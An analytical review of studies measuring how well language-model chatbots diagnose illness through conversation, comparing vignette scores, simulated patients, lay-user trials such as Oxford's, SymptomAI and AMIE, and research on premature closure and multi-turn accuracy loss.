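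Skin specialists who reviewed some of the conversations judged that GPT-4 had gathered a complete relevant history in 71% of them and GPT-3.5 in 31%. The comparison with written cases is slightly unfair because some written cases also describe what a doctor found on examination, while the models were told to ask about symptoms, past illness, medicines and family history. The simulated patient also sometimes denied symptoms that the case didn't mention, as did the one in Saley and colleagues' tests.

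The four models in CRAFT-MD are now old, but later tests have found similar losses. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, on 1,000 cases ranging from common complaints to rare diseases. Each model had up to 16 turns to question a patient and request test results. On average, the models' success was about 20% lower than when they were given the complete case, and the drop was larger for rare and difficult cases. An independent trial of the CRAFT-MD method on neurosurgery exam questions also found that accuracy fell when models had to converse (*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*).

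Long and colleagues measured the questioning directly by breaking each case into separate facts and calculating how many of them the model uncovered:

coverage = relevant facts obtained / all relevant facts in the case

A model that obtains 14 of 28 facts has a coverage of 50%. GPT-5 and its smaller version had fairly low coverage but diagnosed relatively well, while the older Qwen2.5 models obtained more of the facts but used them less well. Larger Qwen2.5 models diagnosed better than smaller ones but were hardly any better at obtaining facts. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with extra medical training, lost more accuracy in conversation than the original. At least in these models, greater size or medical knowledge didn't lead to better questions.

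Coverage counts every fact equally, so learning that a headache peaked within a minute adds no more to the score than learning something that barely changes the diagnosis. A model with low coverage may therefore have asked a few very good questions, which might partly explain GPT-5's results.

### How well do models reason before all the facts are in?

An interviewer needs a good list of possible diagnoses early, because the list determines what to ask next. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested this early reasoning, but the models did not have to ask any questions. The researchers gave 21 models 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and revealed the facts in stages. Each model had to list possible diagnoses, choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment.

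The results received wide coverage because of the contrast between the models' final diagnoses and their differentials. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, states that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. This makes it sound as if the models could rarely suggest a sensible cause until they had the test results.

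Much of the contrast comes from the scoring. The questions had several correct options, and an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A list with five of six correct conditions therefore failed, and so did a list with all six plus one wrong addition. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is:

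0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18

The same answers could then be described as 75% accurate or as having an 82% failure rate.

The two scoring rules give quite different pictures:

| Scoring rule | Early differential | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for a perfect answer | Below 20% | Above 60% |
| Partial credit | About 75% | About 85 to 95% |

The top row follows from the failure rates that HealthDay (2026) reports for the 21 models, which are above 80% for the differential and below 40% for the final diagnosis. The partial-credit figures come from a commentary on the medical website Peter Attia MD, which gives the 85 to 95% range for final diagnosis and treatment together. The press release seems to have combined the strict score for the differential with the partial-credit score for the final diagnosis. Under partial credit, the claim of over 90% appears to hold only for the better models.

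The differential diagnosis was still the weakest stage under either rule. In Rao and colleagues' statistical model of accuracy on each question, differential questions scored 8 points lower than questions about choosing tests, and final-diagnosis questions scored 13 points higher than those same test questions. The 21-point gap between differential and final-diagnosis questions is substantial but much less dramatic than the headline figure.

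Rao and colleagues attribute the gap to the models settling on a single answer too early. The failure rate can't confirm this, because a list that is too long also counts as a failure. A perfect score on the final diagnosis is also easier to get if there are fewer correct options to find. The study didn't test doctors, so it can't show whether they would have written better lists under the same rule.

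The models might have done better with optional reasoning settings switched on, but the researchers left them off. Models designed for reasoning still scored higher overall than the rest. One medical student marked each answer. The cases were public, so the models may have seen them before.

The most important limit of this step-by-step test for studying incomplete descriptions is that it supplied the next facts whatever the model had suggested. A model that left a brain bleed off its early list of possible diagnoses would still receive the CT result. In a real conversation, after the same omission, nobody might ask about the onset or recommend a scan. The test can therefore detect a weak early list but can't measure how much it damages the rest of the interview. Susana Manso García, a general practitioner quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised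 medical diagnosis* (2026), praised the study's design but noted that it didn't assess interaction between doctor and patient.

### A chatbot that diagnosed better than doctors

The strongest evidence that a language model can conduct a good medical interview comes from AMIE, a research system that Google trained for diagnostic conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played patients from 159 scenarios written for medical examinations in India, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each patient had two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which.

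Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each listed between three and ten possible diagnoses. Three specialists judged the lists for each scenario without knowing who had written them. AMIE's accuracy was significantly higher at every list length, from top-1 to top-10. The doctors listed only about five conditions on average, which put them at a disadvantage in the top-10 comparison but can't explain AMIE's lead in top-1 accuracy. Specialists also preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26.

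Before each response, AMIE summarises what the patient has reported, updates its list of possible diagnoses and notes which missing facts would help most. Its training included about 89,000 transcripts of real consultations and many simulated consultations in which another copy of the model criticised its questions. Most general chatbots have had much less preparation for interviewing patients, so AMIE's results may not apply to them.

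Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose patients from the doctors' conversations. It did about as well as it did from its own, and both sets of diagnoses were better than the doctors'. AMIE was therefore roughly as good as the doctors at obtaining facts and better at interpreting them. By cutting the conversations short, the researchers found that both AMIE and the doctors had usually obtained enough information for an accurate differential diagnosis within the first ten turns.

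The doctors had only two practice sessions with live text chat, and most are more used to speaking with patients. In a later AMIE study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), both sides could use video. On a scale from 0 to 1, patient actors gave AMIE 0.89 for politeness and the doctors 0.88, and gave both 0.87 for listening. These similar scores suggest that text chat had made the doctors seem less personable in the earlier study, but the ratings don't measure diagnostic accuracy.

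AMIE's success is consistent with the large losses in accuracy when models must gather the facts themselves, because the studies made different comparisons. Ravenda and colleagues compared each model with itself when it had all the facts, while Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with doctors who also had to ask. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot correctly diagnoses 85% of cases when given all the facts and 60% when it must interview the patient, while a doctor diagnoses 75% with all the facts and 50% by interview. The chatbot loses 25 percentage points by having to ask, but its interview score is still ten points higher than the doctor's. The AMIE study didn't include complete cases, so it couldn't measure how much accuracy AMIE or the doctors lost.

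The two sets of cases also require different kinds of questioning. Examination scenarios are designed for a short consultation, and ten turns were often enough. The diagnosis in a journal case may depend on a biopsy or an unusual exposure that a doctor would think to ask about only after several other findings. A system could match a family doctor at questioning patients in the examination scenarios and still miss much of the evidence in the journal cases.

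AMIE's test was also less demanding because only 13 of the 159 scenarios had a correct answer other than a new disease, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. A system that tends to suspect illness would therefore lose little accuracy on this test.

The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners with experience of such examinations, so they probably understood the questions better than most patients would. In separate simulations, AMIE was less accurate when the patient had low English literacy. Replacing actors with language models doesn't solve the problem, because chatbots reach the right diagnosis more often with AI-simulated patients than with real people (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

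## What happens when members of the public do the describing?

Members of the public may not know their case as well as actors who play patients, or answer every question a program asks, as simulated patients do. Two large randomised studies tested chatbots with members of the public and seem to reach opposite results. In an Oxford trial, people who consulted a chatbot about a written case were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who looked it up in their usual way. In Google's SymptomAI study, people described their own symptoms, and the chatbot's list usually included the diagnosis they said a doctor had given them. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted as a right answer.

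### Ten scenarios, three chatbots and a search engine

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which covered illnesses including a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage. In the haemorrhage scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Every scenario also included details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

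Participants chose the care they needed on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three groups had to consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the combined list.

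The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |
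| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right care | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users named one a third of the time (odds of 1 to 2), the control group did so about 47% of the time. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

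The results were less damning for choosing care, where the chatbot groups did about as well as the control group. Of all answers, 43% were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all the groups tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough. The models themselves were weaker at this task. They chose the right care in only 56% of cases when given the whole scenario, so many participants would have received the wrong advice even with perfect communication.

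Participants may not have noticed that the chatbots had not helped them. Those who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing care and had been worse at naming conditions.

### Where the right answer went missing

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario and in 69% when they talked to a participant. Participants named one in 34.5% of cases or less in their own answers. The first drop is about 26 percentage points and the second at least 34, so more than half of the loss happened after a chatbot had already mentioned a relevant condition.

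This doesn't fit well with Breda and colleagues' view that the Oxford results were poor largely because participants gave incomplete or misrepresented information. Missing facts can explain some or all of the first drop, but not the second.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. More symptoms came up later in seven of those 16, because the chatbot asked or the participant volunteered them. No more came up in the other nine. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Thirty conversations are too few for precise percentages, but they suggest that incomplete first messages were common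 even among people who had all the facts in writing.

The chatbots also contributed to the first drop. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some participants narrowed the conversation themselves with questions like "Could this be related to stress?"

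Two conversations with GPT-4o about the haemorrhage scenario ended in opposite advice. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to go to an emergency room. It told the other that it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested a dark, quiet room and over-the-counter painkillers. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the replies.

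Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences". That may be right, but a chatbot can also give different replies to identical messages, so one pair of conversations can't prove that the word "suddenly" caused the difference. It is also hard to blame the participant for the second reply, because a severe headache with a stiff neck is reason enough to ask how quickly the pain began, and GPT-4o gave its advice without asking.

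The second drop occurred because participants were barely better than chance at telling the chatbots' good suggestions from the bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants ended up naming an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have produced about 34%.

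This is partly a failure of the chatbots, because a person without medical training has little basis for choosing between a migraine and a haemorrhage if the reply presents them as equal possibilities. But some participants gave weak reasons for their choices. Two in the sample appeared to treat the chatbot as a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

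The Oxford team's public statements emphasise different causes. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the problem to the models' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, attributes it to people struggling to get useful advice from models that have the knowledge. The transcripts support both explanations.

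The trial's comparison between the models alone and the participants is a little unfair to the participants. An answer was correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that lists many conditions has more chances to be right than a person who names one or two. This could make the models look better alone than they would if each had to give a single answer. It doesn't affect the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, because both groups answered the same question in the same way.

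### Exam questions and simulated users missed the problem

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions and, increasingly, test conversation with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues checked whether either kind of test would have predicted their own results.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios, taken from MedQA, a standard set based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%, and their exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons. More importantly, the exam scores were largely unrelated to how well the participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got the matching scenario right.

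Exam questions and vignettes start after someone has turned a patient's experience into an orderly case, so a high score on them doesn't show whether a system can help with that step. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing step the "preformulation gap".

The researchers simulated users by having GPT-4o play the participant. It received a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. It did this ten times for each combination of scenario and chatbot. These simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right care in 57.3%. Human participants using the same chatbots did so in at most 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively.

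The simulated participants did not overestimate human performance by a steady amount, so their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios and chatbots cause trouble. If they had matched people perfectly, a scenario on which they scored ten points higher would also have been ten points easier for humans. Human scores for choosing care rose by only two to three points, depending on the chatbot, and for naming conditions there was no relationship between simulated and human scores.

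The simulated participants were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right care either every time or never, while real participants' choices varied. A language model playing a patient tends to pick out the same facts from the text and interpret the reply the same way each time, whereas real participants differ in details such as whether they mention the sudden onset.

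This weakens many of the results on how well systems ask questions, because most of those tests used simulated patients. It doesn't make them worthless. The simulated participants in Oxford had to decide what to say, understand the reply and choose an answer, while the simulated patients in Ravenda and colleagues' test only answered questions. Giving every model the same patient is a reasonable way to compare how well models ask. But the resulting accuracy can't be read as a forecast for the public, and the Oxford results suggest that it will usually be too high. (The Oxford team tried only one kind of simulated user, with a short set of instructions, and a better one might come closer.)

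### Nearly 14,000 people with symptoms of their own

Breda and colleagues avoided written cases altogether. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Fitbit users in the United States could describe their own symptoms to a chatbot in the app, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation. All the conversations used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model that Google has since replaced. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, which differed only in their instructions:

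- In the user-led version, the model responded as it normally would but kept to health topics.
- The fixed checklist had it work through the questions of a standard history.
- The flexible checklist covered the same ground, but the model could choose its own wording and skip irrelevant questions.
- Free questioning with a running list left the questions to the model, which also updated its five leading suggestions after every answer.
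- Free questioning with a final list was similar, but the model gave its suggestions only at the end.

The checklist versions were limited to six turns, with at most two questions per turn. Participants reported any diagnosis they had received from a healthcare provider, straight away or in a follow-up survey two weeks later. Three family doctors then reviewed 517 of the conversations with a usable diagnosis. The main score was top-5 accuracy, with the reported diagnosis treated as the correct answer.

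All four versions that led the interview were more accurate than the user-led one, by 27.6% on average. If that is a relative gain, the user-led version's accuracy was a little under 60%. The two checklist versions together reached 77.5%, and the two free-questioning versions reached 72.1%.

The gap between checklists and free questioning could easily be chance (p = 0.235), but that doesn't show that the two approaches are equally good. If the 517 conversations were spread evenly over the five versions, a comparison of any two would include only about 200 conversations, and the checklists could be up to about 14 points better or 3 points worse. The safer conclusion is that a chatbot can improve on a user-led chat by asking the ordinary questions taught in medical schools, without inventing clever ones.

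Part of the advantage over the user-led version may come from differences in the final list of possible conditions rather than from the questions. The user-led version had no detailed instructions for that list and sometimes didn't produce one, so the researchers had to generate the missing lists from the transcripts for one of their later analyses. A conversation that includes two possible conditions has fewer chances of a match than one that includes five.

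Users also don't always answer a chatbot's questions fully. In one conversation that the reviewing doctors rated as poor, the user's first message was "Fatigue". The chatbot asked how long it had lasted, how severe it was and what else was wrong. The user replied "Headache". After more questions, the user added that the fatigue had lasted about a year and sometimes interfered with daily life. The chatbot then gave a general list of causes, from anaemia to lack of sleep. The list included "thyroid disorders", and the person's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid illness.

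In a better conversation, the user began by reporting an urgent need to urinate, lower abdominal pain, bloating and cloudy urine. The chatbot asked one or two questions at a time and got a usable answer each time. It listed a urinary tract infection first, which matched the reported diagnosis. But the user's opening complaint was already detailed enough to suggest that diagnosis.

The comparison with doctors needs some care. For each conversation, two of the three doctors read the transcript, with the chatbot's suggestions removed, and each wrote a list of five possible diagnoses. The third doctor then ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them. According to Breda and colleagues, the chatbot's list came first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The chatbot was also more accurate. When its list and a doctor's were compared and only one contained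 the reported diagnosis, that list was the chatbot's about 2.6 times as often as the doctor's.

The doctors could read the conversation but couldn't ask questions, look at the patient or consult a reference work. The result shows that the chatbot interpreted these transcripts better than the doctors did, not that it would beat a doctor who conducted the interview. Breda and colleagues think this limitation matters little, because the chatbot also did better on conversations that the doctors considered complete. Its advantage was largest where the doctors had little confidence in their own lists.

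### Whose conversations counted?

The accuracy figures cover a small part of the study. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 people, or 9%, supplied a usable diagnosis, and the doctors reviewed fewer than 4% of all conversations. The 1,228 were similar to the rest in age and in the kinds of illness the chatbot suggested. But people who go to a doctor, get a clear diagnosis and report it may well have illnesses that are easier to identify.

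The researchers also removed the least informative conversations. They excluded those with fewer than ten words from the user and used Gemini to discard those from which no medical assessment was possible. That is reasonable in a study of diagnostic accuracy, but it leaves out the users whose descriptions were most incomplete. Accuracy would presumably be lower for everyone who typed something into the app.

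The reported diagnoses may also have been wrong, because participants may have misremembered or misunderstood what they were told. Some already had a diagnosis when they described their symptoms, and someone who has lived with an illness for years knows which details are relevant. Others saw the chatbot's list before their appointment and could have mentioned it to the doctor, which would make the doctor's diagnosis match the list more often.

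To help check whether the result depends on Fitbit users, the researchers surveyed 1,509 people from a general consumer panel who had recently been ill and received a diagnosis. They then gave the survey answers to the model as if they came from a conversation. An automated rater found the diagnosis in the model's top five for 77.7% of the survey group and 72.6% of the Fitbit users. (These figures follow the paper's tables, which agree with each other, but its text swaps the two.) The survey group had an easier task because everyone in it already knew their diagnosis.

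Longer descriptions weren't necessarily more useful. Gemini's top-5 accuracy was 91.5% on 50 short vignettes averaging 78 words, but 72.6% on the Fitbit conversations, which averaged 748 words. A doctor who writes a vignette has already picked out the facts that matter, and the extra words in the conversations didn't make up for the lack of that selection.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

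The two headline figures, at most 34.5% and up to 77.5%, answer different questions:

| | Oxford trial | SymptomAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who described the symptoms | People acting out a written scenario | People with their own symptoms |
| Who led the conversation | The user | The user in one version, the chatbot in four |
| What counted as right | A relevant condition in the user's own answer | The reported diagnosis in the chatbot's list of five |
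| Source of the right answer | Four doctors who read the scenario | The user's report of what a healthcare provider had told them |
| Did it measure the user's choice of care? | Yes | No |

Most of the gap comes from differences in scoring. In the Oxford study, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, which is the closest equivalent to SymptomAI's score. That is slightly below the 72 to 78% for the SymptomAI versions that led the interview, and somewhat above the estimate for the user-led version. The cases and the rules for a match were too different for a close comparison, but by this measure the studies hardly conflict.

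The SymptomAI study didn't test what users concluded from the list. If half of the people who saw the right condition went on to name it, roughly as in the Oxford study, the list's 77.5% accuracy would become about 39% for users. Nobody knows whether this would happen with people who are really ill. The automated rater found the reported diagnosis at the top of the list in only 43% of the Fitbit conversations, so a user who simply believed the top suggestion would be wrong more often than right.

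Who leads the conversation probably explains some of the remaining difference. In the Oxford sample, nine of the 30 participants never supplied enough information, and the chatbots had no instructions to ask for it. SymptomAI shows that such instructions help with real users, which is an argument for having chatbots interview them.

It is less clear whether acting made the results better or worse. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) stresses that the Oxford participants were pretending to be patients. They earned £2.25 and had no pain to relieve, so they may have put less effort into the conversation than a worried person would. They could also answer a chatbot's question only if the scenario covered it, whereas a person with stomach pain can press on the spot and report what happens. But they had every important fact in front of them in plain English, while a real patient may not have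 noticed, for example, how fast a headache peaked. Bean and colleagues chose written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledge that this left out the urgency and stress of a real illness.

### AMIE with patients at a clinic

Google's AMIE, which did better than primary care doctors when actors played the patients, has since been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care practice. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 and led the conversation. It asked about the symptoms, tested its leading hypotheses and summarised the information it had gathered so that the patient could correct any errors. It presented possible diagnoses only after this step.

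Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions worked out the final diagnoses from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions contained the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 90% of the 98 patients who had attended. The diagnosis was in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. Other doctors found AMIE's lists about as good as the clinic doctors', but considered the clinic doctors' plans for tests and treatment more practical and better value than AMIE's.

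These are strong results for an interview with real patients, but the conditions were favourable. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. Patients had to speak English, have a single main complaint and use a computer rather than a phone, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two patients revealed during the conversation that they had come about one of these excluded problems, although the clinic had recorded a different reason, so an opening complaint can evidently mislead even when a clinic records it.

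The reference diagnoses weren't fully independent of AMIE either. The clinic's doctors received the conversation and AMIE's list of suggestions before the appointment. In 57% of the surveys from doctors who had read them, the doctor thought this had definitely or probably changed what they did. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so a doctor who found AMIE's suggestion plausible could have recorded it as the diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for those with a confirmed diagnosis, although it was high in both groups.

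A doctor also watched every conversation live and talked to the patient afterwards. None of the doctors had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once to check for a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. There was no comparison group, and every patient had an appointment whatever AMIE suggested. The study therefore can't show whether patients would have understood the list well enough to choose the right care on their own.

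Brodeur and colleagues also looked at how AMIE's working list of diagnoses changed during the conversations. The list was usually accurate early on, and AMIE's certainty rose as the conversation continued. But its certainty rose in much the same way when the final list was wrong, so patients and doctors couldn't have used it to tell a right list from a wrong one.

### Do newer models do better with the public?

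The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so whether the result still holds is unknown. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether their users would benefit.

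The evidence on getting the facts, the first half of the problem, is fairly encouraging. AMIE's results show that a system built for interviewing can get enough information from real patients to produce a good list of possible diagnoses, but this may be due more to the interview's design than to a stronger model. When Breda and colleagues gave their existing transcripts to later Gemini models, accuracy improved only slightly. A better model can't recover a fact that the user never mentioned. It might have asked for that fact if it had conducted the interview itself, but existing transcripts can't be used to test this.

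There is almost no new evidence on the second half. Neither SymptomAI nor the AMIE study asked people to name their condition or choose their care after the conversation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, published in August 2026, still relies on the Oxford trial for its figures on members of the public. Its own experiment demonstrated how models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude respond to instructions, but it was not a trial with users.

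The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford study is a Chinese trial registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration*. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to have been published. Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people, nearly five times as many as Oxford, and also used written cases. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, participants first guess without help, then use either DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, or a search engine. The researchers plan to compare the assisted answers with the first guesses, DeepSeek's own answers and doctors' decisions. That should show how much of the model's knowledge reaches users, at least when they are acting out a case.

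## How does a conversation lead to a premature or mistaken diagnosis?

A chatbot can fail to get a fact, misread one, or give up a sound conclusion because the user disagrees. Most of the mistakes that researchers describe fall into five types:

- The chatbot never asks the deciding question. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o suggested painkillers and a dark room to someone with a terrible headache and a stiff neck without asking how fast the pain began.
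- It treats a vague answer as a "no". Suppose it asks whether a headache came on suddenly, and the person replies that it was there when they woke up. That leaves the speed of onset unknown, but the chatbot carries on as if the pain had built up slowly.
- It takes one striking detail for the main problem, as when a chatbot in the Oxford trial focused on the words "Saudi Arabia".
- It keeps an early guess when contrary facts arrive. For instance, it suggests migraine, the person adds that they fainted, and it puts the fainting down to the migraine.
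- It adopts the user's own theory. In an example from Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, a simulated patient claims to have "Vorliera syndrome", which doesn't exist. After one such message, Google's Gemma 3 27B put it at the top of its list in place of the correct diagnosis.

The vague-answer error, in which a model mistakes a patient's uncertainty for a denial, has the least evidence. Unclear answers lowered Gemini's accuracy in Saley and colleagues' tests, but some of those answers were guesses, so the drop doesn't show how often a model makes this error.

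### Settling on an answer too soon

Doctors make similar mistakes, two of which have names in medicine. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before seeking the facts that could overturn it. A doctor would do this by diagnosing another migraine in the woman whose latest headache was unlike her usual ones, without asking whether it was different. Anchoring means giving an early suggestion or remark too much weight when later facts arrive. Her doctor would be anchoring if he learned that this headache was different but still favoured migraine because of her history.

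In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. They counted the replies that gave specific guidance when it would have been safer to ask a question, express uncertainty or send the person to a doctor. The average rate was 30%, but it varied greatly with how alarming the message sounded. When details were missing, the models answered too soon for 5 to 36% of urgent messages and 73 to 96% of messages that sounded harmless.

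The higher range suggests that the models rarely ask questions first when nothing sounds dangerous, which is a problem for a message like "my head really hurts". It doesn't mean that they misdiagnosed nearly everyone. When one message described recurrent hand tremors with no cause or context, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave some interim advice before recommending follow-up care. Its reply scored poorly even though it didn't commit to any one cause. Language models also scored the replies.

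*MedRoundsQA* (2026) let models question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Their diagnoses were 13 to 39 points less accurate than when they had the complete record. Between 90 and 99% of their questions were relevant, but they obtained only 10 to 37% of the information the researchers were looking for. Models that obtained more of this information weren't always more accurate. Kimi-K2.5 obtained 14% and had the best accuracy, 42%, while HuatuoGPT obtained 37% and was right 36% of the time.

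Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, removed the need to ask questions, so that they could study the timing of the answer alone. They split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. In one version, 11 models saw the diagnostic question and the answer options at the start, with an instruction to wait until they had enough information. Even so, more than 55% of their first answers came within two turns. These are the results for four of the models on cases with nine turns:

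| Model | Average turn of first answer | First answer correct | Correct with the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 82.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 80.4% | 96.1% |
| Med42-70B | 1.0 | 40.7% | 90.7% |

Med42-70B has extra medical training, but it nearly always answered before it had seen any clinical facts.

The models could change their answers later, and the stronger ones usually changed them for the better. On the licensing-exam cases, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 76.5% for its first answer to 94.8% for its last, close to its accuracy when given the whole case. It corrected a wrong answer in 20% of cases and abandoned a right one in 1.7%. Med42-70B's accuracy rose from 38.5% to 68.3%, still well below the 86.3% it reached when given the whole case.

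GPT-5-mini could correct its early guesses, but only because the test kept giving it new facts. In Paruchuri and colleagues' chat logs, over half of the health conversations ended after one reply, so the chatbot had no chance to correct its first answer.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether a striking fact triggers an early answer, by revealing laboratory results at turn 2, 5 or 10 in 249 cases. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer as soon as it received the results in 75% of cases at turn 2, but in only 14% at turn 5 and 8% at turn 10. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because the model had often answered before the later turns. When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini answered at once in 45.5% of cases even for illnesses that don't depend much on laboratory results, and early answers to these cases were more often wrong. Few people have test results when they first type a symptom,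 but a dramatic phrase might have a similar effect.

### When the facts arrive in pieces

The best-known study of this problem, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), used 600 non-medical tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems. A simulated user revealed the details of each task one message at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. When the problem is split up, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours instead of the correct five.

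Fifteen models did 39% worse on average, in relative terms, when the details were split across several messages instead of given in one. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 92% of the arithmetic problems from a single message and 71% over several. The models did worse even though a correct answer at any point in the conversation counted. When they got all the pieces in one list, they did about 95% as well as on the original, so the splitting had lost little information.

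The models' consistency fell more than their ability. Their best attempts at a task were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that the models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed full solutions too early and then relied too much on their own wrong attempts. This resembles two diagnostic errors, premature closure followed by anchoring.

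There is some dispute about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. The models in the original test had no warning that more details were coming, which supports this view. Training also seems to reduce the weakness. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to reach 92 to 100% of their single-message performance.

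Newer models still lose accuracy, though less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test with these models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks, scored from 0 to 100, and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. *TurnFlow* (2026), a test with different tasks, likewise found that many failed conversations became solvable when the model got the same information in one message.

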